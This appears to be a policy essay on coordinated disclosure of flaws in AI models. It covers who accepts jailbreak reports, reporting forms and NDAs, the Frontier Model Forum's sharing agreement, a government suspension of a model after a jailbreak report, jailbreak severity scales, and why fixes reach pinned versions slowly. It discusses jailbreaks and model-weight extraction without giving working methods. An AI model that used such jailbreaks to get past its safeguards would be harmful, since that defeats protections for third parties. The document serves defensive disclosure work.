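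Many people who find a flaw give the vendor 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. Project Zero popularized this deadline, and its current 90+30 policy adds 30 days after a patch so users have time to install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets 7 days instead of 90.

In 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, argued that AI tools had made the 90-day window obsolete. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* lists the four assumptions that he thinks no longer hold: that the finder is probably the only person who knows of the flaw, that anyone else will take a while to find it, that the vendor has a comfortable head start, and that attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit.

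Anand reported a flaw that let people shop for free at an online store, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. This is a single case, and nobody knows whether any criminals had also found the flaw, but ten earlier reports make it hard to believe that it would have stayed secret for 90 days. Anand also used a language model to turn published patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. That exploit could only disrupt a service, not take it over, so it was easier to build than some.

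Some maintainers of widely used software doubt that flaws found with AI can be kept secret. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large projects, wrote in April that he was tempted to treat every flaw found with a language model as easy for others to find. Greg KH (2026) replied in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that different groups were reporting the same kernel bugs within the few days it takes to merge a fix. The Linux kernel documentation now tells people who find a bug with AI help that they "must treat it as public". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, wrote that the maintainers of three DNS servers seemed to agree,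 including those of BIND, which was central to the 2008 DNS fix that vendors kept secret until its release.

Part of this complaint is about the work of handling reports. Stanley (2026) said that projects with a 90-day maximum were already "bursting at the seams" with reports, and that handling them all in private added work. Reporters can't see when someone else has privately reported the same bug, so maintainers spend time sorting duplicates. Better tools for handling reports would reduce this work without changing anyone's deadline.

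Another reply in the thread argued that duplicate reports are useful because they indicate what attackers are likely to find. If several people find the same flaw, maintainers have a good reason to fix it first, and the arguments about method are a distraction. The maintainer Willy Tarreau had written that embargoes "now play against security", and Allard (2026) replied that they had always been a poor idea. CERT/CC's guide also warned that a second person can find whatever the first one did, so Anand's point is about how often this happens, not whether it can.

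A less drastic reply is to shorten the time before disclosure. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic aims to share details of flaws it finds in other people's software after 30 days if they are critical or high-severity and 45 days otherwise, or once a patch is out, if sooner. It can depart from this schedule, for instance when a maintainer is making progress near the deadline. Anthropic also says it limits the pace of its reports to what maintainers can absorb, which addresses Stanley's problem. An article summarised in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for governments, vendors and infrastructure operators to coordinate large-scale patching and invest in automated repair.

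Anand's evidence covers two separate changes. If many people find the same flaw at the same time, keeping it secret protects users less, much as *The Oracle's Gambit* predicted, and finders should publish sooner. If attackers can turn a patch into an exploit in minutes, releasing the patch also reveals the flaw, and the harm falls on users who install it late. This doesn't justify delaying a fix, but it makes Project Zero's extra 30 days much less useful, since attackers can study the patch without waiting for the details to be published.

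Dirty Frag is better evidence for the second change than for the first. The Decoder wrote that third parties had discovered the flaw independently, but SiCk describes reading a public fix. James (2026), a Gentoo developer, thanked SiCk for the correction and took the episode as a sign of how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits. SiCk does not mention using AI. The Decoder also reported that Microsoft had confirmed active exploitation within a day. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* quotes Microsoft as describing "limited in-the-wild activity" that might involve either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail.

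### Which conditions hold for AI models

In all four cases, engineers at different companies could agree on what the flaw was and check whether their own product had it. This is also true of some attacks on AI systems. The attack that recovered part of a model's weights depended on two API features, and each company could check whether it offered them. Most jailbreaks are harder to coordinate on because they lack a shared flaw. When Barton-Cooper took his template apart, the parts that mattered differed from model to model, so the companies that received his report had no single flaw they could all fix, even though they saw the same symptom.

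The vendors could also test their fixes. Kaminsky's page gave each visitor a yes or no answer. An AI developer can run a known jailbreak against a new filter, but the result is a success rate that may change when an attacker rewords the request. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, lists as an open question whether models can be "patched" at all.

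Coordinated software fixes can also be partial. The 2008 DNS patch did not remove the flaw, but it made an attacker's guesses thousands of times less likely to succeed. Engineers released it because the improvement was large and the complete remedy, redesigning how DNS answers prove where they come from, would take years. Within weeks, a researcher with two computers on a fast local network got a patched server to accept a forged answer in about ten hours. AI companies could coordinate partial fixes on the same reasoning, but they cannot calculate the improvement. The DNS engineers could work out how many more guesses an attacker would need, while a company with a new filter can only try attacks and count how many succeed.

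The DNS vendors also knew whom to call. For hosted models, Barton-Cooper's 23 models came from only seven developers, and an embargo among so few should be easier to keep than the one in 2008. But a vendor that is easy to identify may still not take part. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of AI vendors had no disclosure channel. Policies that took a position on model extraction usually accepted reports of it (90%), but far fewer did so for jailbreaking (27%). Companies that receive reports don't pass them on to other affected developers by default, according to *FLARE-AI*.

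Boucher's experience suggests how much this matters. He and other colleagues also reported that similar invisible characters could confuse commercial language-processing models. According to Piao and colleagues, he received little response, and most of the model providers made no fix at the time. When some of the same people reported a closely related trick to the makers of compilers and editors, all of them replied and about half agreed to act.

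For models that aren't hosted, there is no list of who to notify. Linux distributors deliver the kernel to millions of machines, so notifying them reaches most users in one step. Inference providers and model hubs could do the same for some users of open-weight models, but an embargo covering everyone with a copy would include people who want the attack to work.

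## How AI developers receive and share reports of attacks

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' chatbots usually has to report it to each company separately, and many of them don't accept the report. If the problem were a software flaw, the researcher could ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to contact all the affected companies.

### Which companies accept reports of jailbreaks

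A company can invite reports of security flaws through a vulnerability disclosure programme, which doesn't pay for them but gives the finder some protection from legal action, or through a bug bounty, which pays for them. Piao and colleagues found that, of 264 AI vendors, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% ran an unpaid programme, and 8% gave only an email address or a similar contact. The rest had no channel.

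Only 8% of companies that make their own models had no reporting channel, which was better than the average. But a company with a channel may still refuse reports of jailbreaks, and most policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them. Google explained that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Other vendors gave similar reasons for excluding AI flaws in general. Meta wrote that some results cannot be reproduced consistently, and OpenAI wrote that some problems cannot be fixed directly.

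Google's first reason comes from ordinary computer security, where a flaw is serious if it lets one customer reach another customer's data. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot reaches only their own conversation, but the victim is often a person outside it, such as the target of a cyberattack. This test therefore misses the harm the safeguards are meant to prevent. Meta's reason is a fair objection to a single odd reply, but an attacker can keep asking.

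Piao and colleagues found seven vendors that changed their terms on AI in 2023 and at least twenty that did so in 2024. Even so, when Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the leading developers in August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their security programmes. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to a safety email address, from which Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

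When a company declares a kind of flaw out of scope, researchers who test for it can also face legal risk. Testing a chatbot for harmful answers breaks most developers' terms of use. Companies often promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith, but this promise, called a safe harbour, may not cover out-of-scope flaws.

### Filling in the forms

Several researchers who had found flaws affecting more than one developer asked the *FLARE-AI* team where to report them. The answer was often to use several systems, each with its own form. The team compared 12 such systems, run by developers, public agencies, security organisations and incident databases. The table shows six of them and the form the team then built.

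| Reporting system | Whose AI systems it covers | Required questions | All questions | Accepts anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's reward programme for AI | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
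| MITRE ATLAS, a non-profit's catalogue of attacks on AI | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

The developers' forms are short, but each sends a report to only one company. The three established systems in the table that cover all companies' products require much more information. Many AI researchers had also never heard of these systems, and knew little even about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic.

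Longer forms do not always ask for the right things. Developers told the team that they need to know the model's version and how the user accessed it, because the same model may run on a website, through an API and inside another firm's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name. Recipients also want to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, since that determines how urgent it is, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms ask about this.

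Eight of the 12 systems, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, provide for some coordination with other organisations. But the team found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even those whose models could plausibly have the same weakness.

### Bug bounties and non-disclosure agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that get their models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades the report by criteria the researcher cannot see.

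Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary, because a criminal could use a jailbreak before the company blocks it, but they object that the secrecy doesn't end. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". Under OpenAI's terms, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the embargo ends after a few months, and the researcher can meanwhile warn other affected companies.

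The *FLARE-AI* survey reports that the Anthropic and OpenAI forms in the table do allow public disclosure. The forms and the NDAs probably belong to different programmes, since the forms cover security flaws in general and the NDAs apply to the bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks. A researcher may therefore face opposite rules at the same company, with the stricter ones applying to the jailbreaks that could do the most harm.

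Even after one company fixes a jailbreak, the same method may still work on competitors' models, pinned versions or open-weight models, which is a reason to keep it secret. But the other developers also need to know about it, and the NDAs may prevent that.

Researchers who won't sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) have few good choices. Many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead. Anthropic has written that a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there is no legitimate and well-paid channel. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, comments on the forum Hacker News were mostly critical, and one person working in the area wrote that an NDA was a lot to ask. Forum comments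 don't measure how many skilled testers stay away, and a bounty that pays well may still attract enough of them.

### CERT/CC's notices on AI

CERT/CC can notify several AI developers of an attack at once, as it does with software vendors. In 2025 it published a notice about a jailbreak called Inception, which affected models from several vendors. When CERT/CC coordinates a report, no single vendor can keep the finding secret forever.

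When CERT/CC announces a software flaw, customers learn which patch to install, but a person who uses a hosted chatbot has nothing to install. A notice about a jailbreak therefore mainly helps developers who were not in the private discussions and companies that have built products on the affected models. It can also embarrass a developer that has done nothing about the jailbreak. But it tells attackers that the weakness exists, and if some vendors treat jailbreaks as out of scope, CERT/CC cannot make them act before the announcement.

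According to *FLARE-AI*, CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE have begun to handle AI flaws within their existing procedures, but AI researchers and developers have yet to make full use of them. The paper suggests that closer ties with these organisations could improve coordination considerably.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The leading developers also have a private arrangement. In March 2025 all the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about risks from the most advanced models. The announcement, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, lists what they may share:

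- vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as information about people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- worrying capabilities, for instance in biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Before the agreement, the Forum had already tried something similar on a small scale. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms.

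The members of the Frontier Model Forum are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's policy brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine purposes for which a firm may use the information it receives. A firm could, for example, use a jailbreak of a competitor's model to improve its own filters, test its own model or train that model against the same method. All nine purposes concern safety or security, so using the competitor's weakness in a sales pitch would fall outside them.

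The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures, and that these had supported their efforts to make models safer. The Forum has also used the exchange to prepare test data and guidance on requests that could serve either a scientist or an attacker. It has not published how many jailbreaks the firms shared, how quickly the recipients acted or which models became harder to break. Outsiders can't tell how much the members use the channel, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public information on this.

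The Forum's limited membership is the larger problem. Of the seven developers in Barton-Cooper's 23-model test, only Anthropic, Google and Meta are members. SpaceXAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are not, so if members share a jailbreak only with each other, they could block it in their own products while it still works elsewhere. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with other leading AI companies, which would help if those companies accept.

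Outside researchers are not part of the exchange either. OpenAI may pass a report from its bounty program to the other members, but the agreement is voluntary, so the researcher who sent the report can't be sure it will.

### FLARE-AI's routing

FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is meant to save researchers from filling out repeated forms. The person reporting a flaw first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. Because even holding evidence of the last kind can be a crime, a person who answers yes to that question gets advice on which authorities to contact, and the system does not take the report.

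For everything else, the researcher's answers determine which further questions appear. The researcher can just download the finished report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The software suggests recipients, and if the researcher names an affected model, these include its developer and relevant coordinators and incident databases. It writes the report in a standard format that the recipients' systems can read, so nobody has to retype it.

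Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to the tool, and it can pass reports into CERT/CC's coordination process. It keeps no central store of reports that a thief could steal, but every recipient holds a copy. If each party has a 2% chance of leaking a secret, as guessed earlier, sending a jailbreak to seven developers carries about a 13% chance of a leak, and sending it to three dozen organisations about 52%. A careful researcher would report first to the developers who can act, and to the databases later.

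No one has published evidence on whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up fixes. The team tested early versions with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had already found, and it lists a proper evaluation as future work. It consulted 49 experts, mainly from North American and European organisations, and warns that small developers may struggle to connect their systems. A company that ignores jailbreaks sent to its own email address could also ignore well-formatted reports sent through FLARE-AI.

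### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a report of a jailbreak led the US government to restrict access to Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Claude Mythos 5, days after Anthropic released them. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

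The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that the company said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same and that defenders use this ability every day.

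Anthropic added that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It doubted that any developer could make a model perfectly resistant, and it argued that a general rule of recalling products over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost every new release. These claims come from the company that had just lost its main product, and the government did not set out its evidence in the letter.

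The Trump administration and Anthropic already had a bad relationship. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* describes an earlier dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Secretary had called the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic had sued. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, accepted that the government should be able to block a dangerous model but said the suspension order did not follow a clear, rules-based process. Anthropic made much the same argument.

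The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the directive. Accounts of what changed in the meantime differ in emphasis. According to Bove (2026) in Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says that Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, and the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* says that it added safeguards. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at first.

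The order stopped misuse of Fable 5 extremely quickly, but it also blocked all legitimate use that evening. Attackers lost almost nothing if Anthropic is right that other public models had the same ability. The suspension may still have been worthwhile if officials knew of something worse than the demonstration. Outsiders could not tell which was true, partly because the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was.

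### Anthropic's severity scale and open channel

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of such a measure, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each step to be several times more serious than the last. A rater scores the jailbreak on four points and adds the results:

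- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- breadth, or how many different attacks it helps with;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little skill and effort it takes to turn the method into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the method.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which the rater can raise but not lower. The rater might raise it, for instance, if a fix will take a long time or if combining the jailbreak with another makes it more dangerous.

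Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, to show how capability gain depends on the attacker's alternatives. Just before the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that made a model find it would have rated highly, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, since every security scanner detects the flaw.

By this standard, the technique behind the June directive would probably have scored zero, if Anthropic described it accurately. That result is reasonable for a method that finds known flaws, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which proposed the scale immediately after a dispute about the technique. A government might also reasonably worry about what a narrow jailbreak suggests about the remaining safeguards. The four scores reflect that concern only if the rater chooses to raise the level.

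Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider its terms much more open than is usual in the industry. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. But the programme pays nothing and does not cover chemical or biological weapons.

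Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's open and closed programmes to outside pressure, because the open one appeared soon after the government acted. The timing supports this explanation, but the programmes also cover different subjects. A company can often repair a software flaw after an attacker learns of it, while instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous once someone has them. That danger would justify keeping the model's answers secret, and perhaps the prompts, but it doesn't explain a ban on saying months later that a jailbreak existed and the company had fixed it.

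### The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released Version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. It asked for comments by 21 December and, according to Tom's Hardware, advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. Like Anthropic's scale, the framework covers only cyberattacks. Kumari writes in *Explained* that it is meant to give developers a common method to help them decide which weaknesses to fix first.

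A rater scores the jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four components. Capability gain and capability scope together measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | The model attacks about as well as one with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for a single action or target and can't be adapted | Works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
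| Ease of deployment | Needs a highly skilled person to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The severity and likelihood scores combine into a final rating from low to critical, and the capability-gain score limits how low or high that rating can go. According to the Forum, a score of zero means that companies should handle the jailbreak under their normal policies, not that it is harmless.

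The Forum's framework closely resembles Anthropic's scale. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm that the company helped write the document. If the Forum's version becomes the standard, developers will at least not have to choose between two nearly identical systems.

### What a shared rating can settle

A common severity scale would remove one cause of argument. A researcher may now think a jailbreak is critical while the developer grades it as minor, and neither can point to an agreed definition. With a shared scale, they could instead disagree about a particular score, such as whether a novice could use the method. Governments could also ask for the rating before they act, and a company that received the same jailbreak from two researchers could explain why it gave both the same response.

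The scores still depend on judgement, especially for capability gain, which counts most. To score it, the rater has to know what other models and tools can do, including those on criminal markets. The developer of the broken model may be well placed to find out, but it also has a reason to conclude that its product added little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their criteria in enough detail for an independent expert to apply them, and to let researchers appeal. Neither scale reduces this problem unless someone other than the developer can check the score.

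Ease of discovery raises a different problem, because publication changes it. On Anthropic's scale, a method known only to a trusted researcher who keeps it secret may score 0 for discoverability, but it scores the maximum once it is public. This is a reasonable measure of current danger, but it means that a method kept confidential gets a lower rating, and possibly a slower fix, than a published one. A company could avoid this by prioritizing a confidential jailbreak according to the score it would have if it leaked.

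Neither scale measures how many companies an attack affects, but 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from Mozilla's AI bug bounty, does. Its score gives 25% of the weight to the share of vendors affected, 15% to the share of models affected, 30% to how many harmful subjects the method works on, and 30% to the quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has an average quality of 80% scores 6.95 out of 10. If the same method affected only 1 vendor and 2 models, it would score 5.2.

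This avoids the problem described earlier, in which five companies each dismiss a shared jailbreak because it works on the other four. But the 0DIN score doesn't measure capability gain, so a jailbreak that produces detailed but freely available information could rate highly. The number of vendors affected is more useful when kept separate from the severity rating, since it shows whom to notify and the rating shows how urgently.

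Each company also still chooses its own deadline. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with three systems from software security. CVSS, the best known, rates how severe a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to use it, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it. The jailbreak scales combine severity and likelihood of use. Their published descriptions don't commit a developer to accept a report of a critical jailbreak, fix it within a certain number of days or warn competitors.

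### The case for a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearing house take over most of this work. It would accept jailbreaks all year from researchers whose identity it had checked, and grade them by a public standard with the help of outside specialists. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help the researcher publish and would pay them a reward from a fund that the developers supply. It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks people had found in each model and how long the fixes took.

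The Forum's brief argues for a narrower, more private exchange because companies share less if they expect a report to lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a commercial disadvantage. They also have to protect their intellectual property and comply with competition law, which restricts what rivals may discuss. A channel open to everyone can also overwhelm its members with unchecked reports. The Forum wants the voluntary exchange kept separate from any legal duty to report incidents, so that sharing a warning doesn't in itself trigger that duty.

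Some of these concerns don't apply well to the clearing house. Competition law is a reason to have a neutral body pass information between rivals, as the Forum already does for its six members. The clearing house would reduce the burden on companies if it checked reports before sending them on. The fear of lawsuits is real and explains why a company might prefer not to receive a report, but it gives the public little reason to accept the arrangement. Developers have also sought protection through legislation. OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, then retreated after public criticism. Anthropic opposed the bill.

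The Fable 5 episode strengthens the objection about governments. If a clearing house had told officials about every jailbreak as soon as it arrived, a developer might have faced a suspension before it could reproduce the attack. Companies that feared this would be reluctant to take part, and the proposal depends on their money and cooperation. A severity rating from the clearing house would help, since officials would learn at once whether a jailbreak was narrow or universal. Governments would also need to agree in advance what they would do at each severity level, and a voluntary body can't make them.

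A clearing house would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks, many of them not yet fixed, that would be worth stealing. The Forum's members already run this risk with their own collections, but a body that accepted reports about every developer would probably have a larger collection. It could reduce the risk by deleting the prompts after each fix and keeping only a description and the dates.

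Developers could carry out part of the proposal without a new institution. Each could publish the number of serious jailbreaks reported to it, their ratings and the time it took to fix them. This would give attackers almost no help, and it would show which companies act on private reports and which act only after somebody publishes the attack. Companies could also rewrite their NDAs so that a researcher can tell other affected developers immediately and describe the finding in general terms after the fix. Anthropic already allows both for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

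## Why fixes reach applications, pinned versions and devices slowly

After a developer makes a fix, the time it takes to reach each user depends on how it is distributed. In the earlier illustration, that delay was long enough to turn a gain from publishing into a loss.

### Average exposure when a fix spreads gradually

When many separate parties have to install a fix, you can describe their speed by a half-life, the time in which half of the still-exposed systems receive it. With a half-life of h days, half the systems are still exposed after h days, a quarter after 2h and an eighth after 3h. Summing the exposed share over all days gives the average exposure time, h/ln 2, or about 1.44h.

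If exposure has a half-life of 7 days, meaning that half of the systems still exposed are fixed every 7 days, a system stays exposed for about 10 days on average. With a half-life of 180 days, the average is about 260 days, and one system in twenty is still exposed after about 778 days. The average is longer than the half-life because the slowest systems stay exposed much longer than the rest.

This average can replace TP in the earlier formula. In the worked example, deployers on pinned versions were exposed for 300 days without publication and 180 days with it, and publication made the rate of misuse five times as high. For these deployers, publishing breaks even when TP is 60 days, which corresponds to a half-life of about 42 days. If 180 days were the half-life rather than the average, the value of publishing for this group would fall from −600 to about −1,000.

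The nearest measurements come from ordinary software, where the half-life tends to lengthen over time. Heartbleed, disclosed in April 2014, was a flaw in a program that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Zakir Durumeric and co-authors estimated that year that it had affected between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites. Two days after disclosure, 11% were still vulnerable, so the number had halved every day or two. Patching levelled off after about two weeks, and almost two months after disclosure about 3% were still vulnerable, so after the first two days the number halved roughly once a month on average.

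That 3% is between one in eighteen and one in eight of the sites that originally had the flaw. Attacks had started within a day. If the 3% stayed exposed for a year and all the other sites were fixed in two days, the average exposure would be between 22 and 47 days, nearly all of it from the sites that were slow to fix the flaw.

Durumeric's team also tested whether warning operators directly helps. About three weeks after Heartbleed was disclosed, they contacted the operators of some servers that were still vulnerable and delayed contacting a comparison group. About 40% of the contacted group patched, against 27% of the comparison group. The warnings raised the patching rate by almost half even though Heartbleed had already been in the news around the world, but most of the operators who received one didn't patch in that period.

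### Why deployers stay on an old version

Switching models is usually harder than applying a patch like the one for Heartbleed, because a new model can behave differently in ways nobody intended. OpenAI tells developers that the same instructions may work differently from one release to the next, and it recommends using pinned versions and a set of tests. Deployers typically develop their instructions by trial and error on one release, so switching may undo that work.

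Switching models also takes more work the longer a team waits. The engineer's blog post *The Ship-and-Pin Trap* (tianpan.co, 2026) argues that pinning seems harmless for about six months because outputs stay stable. Meanwhile, each new prompt the team tunes relies a little more on how the old model reads instructions or handles ambiguity, so the team has much more to retest when it has to switch.

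A supplier's contract may also require its product to keep performing as it did in the customer's acceptance test. A bank may have to validate a model before using it in lending decisions, and a maker of medical software may have to show a regulator that a changed version is still safe. These checks slow down security fixes, but they also stop bad changes from reaching patients and borrowers.

A careful firm might decide to test a new version before switching, even when a published attack works against the old one. Suppose its assistant answers 10,000 requests a day, an untested switch would spoil 1% of the answers, and a published prompt injection would succeed against the old version once every ten days. Over ten days, switching without testing would spoil 1,000 answers, while waiting would allow one successful attack. Testing first makes sense unless the attack does more than 1,000 times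 as much harm as a spoiled answer. A leaked medical file might do that much harm, but an embarrassing reply would not. Like a slow AI company, the firm may also leave out of this comparison the harm that a jailbreak of its assistant does to third parties.

Firms can reduce this burden by keeping a set of test questions ready. Microsoft advises customers to list every application with its model version, upgrade setting and the person responsible, and says they can't do a controlled migration without this list. A firm without one may read about an attack and not realise that its product is affected. Switching models can make a large difference. For example, Barton-Cooper's jailbreak worked every time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never on Claude Sonnet 5.

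### Retirement rules

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic doesn't change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, the name an application uses to request a model. An improved model gets a new ID, so deployers have to change the ID in their code to get it. They can put this off until Anthropic retires the old model.

OpenAI and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* set out how much warning developers get before a model is retired. Microsoft's Foundry and Amazon's Bedrock, two cloud services that resell access to models, have their own rules. AWS's *Model lifecycle* lists the rules for Bedrock.

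| Service | Minimum notice before retirement | What happens to an application that has not switched |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants and image models, sometimes only 2 weeks for previews | Its requests fail, unless the customer has arranged dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic's API | 60 days for publicly released models | Its requests fail |
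| Microsoft Foundry | 60 days, with a date normally fixed at 18 months after launch | Microsoft moves it to the replacement, unless the customer has opted out or uses reserved capacity |
| Amazon Bedrock (models launched since 7 September 2026) | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | Its requests fail, unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider |

Anthropic gave about six months' notice in the first half of 2025, but every retirement it has announced since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days. For example, it announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ended access on 30 November. OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it would shut down GPT-5 on 11 December, but it gave developers on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, without stating why the six-month rule did not apply. Shorter notice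 moves applications onto safer models sooner but leaves deployers less time to test.

These deadlines start when the developer decides to retire a model, and that decision may have nothing to do with an attack. Anthropic has committed to keeping Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, available until at least 22 September 2027. A deployer who reads about an attack on that model at the start of December 2026 could stay on it for more than nine months without missing any deadline.

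Retiring the old model could work as a security measure if it happened soon after an attack was published. Suppose deployers switch with a half-life of 180 days, and the developer announces the retirement on the day the attack is published. With 60 days' notice, average exposure falls from 260 days to about 54, just under the break-even point, and the value of publishing through these deployers is about +32. With six months' notice, average exposure is about 131 days and the value is about −357. The calculation counts an application that stops working as protected, because the attack no longer affects it, but its owner may disagree.

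OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice when safety or compliance requires it, and Microsoft can order an emergency retirement of a model with security problems. Neither company says how serious a jailbreak would have to be to justify this. Using this power for every universal jailbreak would break customers' products several times a year, so companies will probably save it for much worse cases.

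### Cloud platforms with their own schedules

Many firms buy access to a model through a cloud platform, so the developer's retirement dates may not apply to them. Microsoft retired the August 2024 release of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026 and moved its standard customers to GPT-5.1. OpenAI will keep serving the same release to its own customers until 14 January 2027, 289 days later. Customised copies that some Microsoft customers had trained from that release can keep running until 1 October 2027. So whether a weakness in that release is still open depends on where a firm bought the model and whether the firm customised it.

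Foundry's standard customers can choose to upgrade whenever a new default appears, only when the old version expires, or never. Customers with reserved capacity, which Microsoft calls provisioned deployments, always have to handle the migration themselves, although Microsoft can move their traffic in 20 to 30 minutes with no downtime. The slow part is evaluating the replacement, which becomes available in their regions only about 30 days before the old model retires.

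Customers who keep the default settings tend to get changes sooner. Foundry also has a model router, which picks a model for each request from a pool. In August 2026 Microsoft removed several old models from the pool and added newer ones. Teams on the default configuration received the change automatically, but teams that had chosen their own subset of models had to make it themselves, according to InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026).

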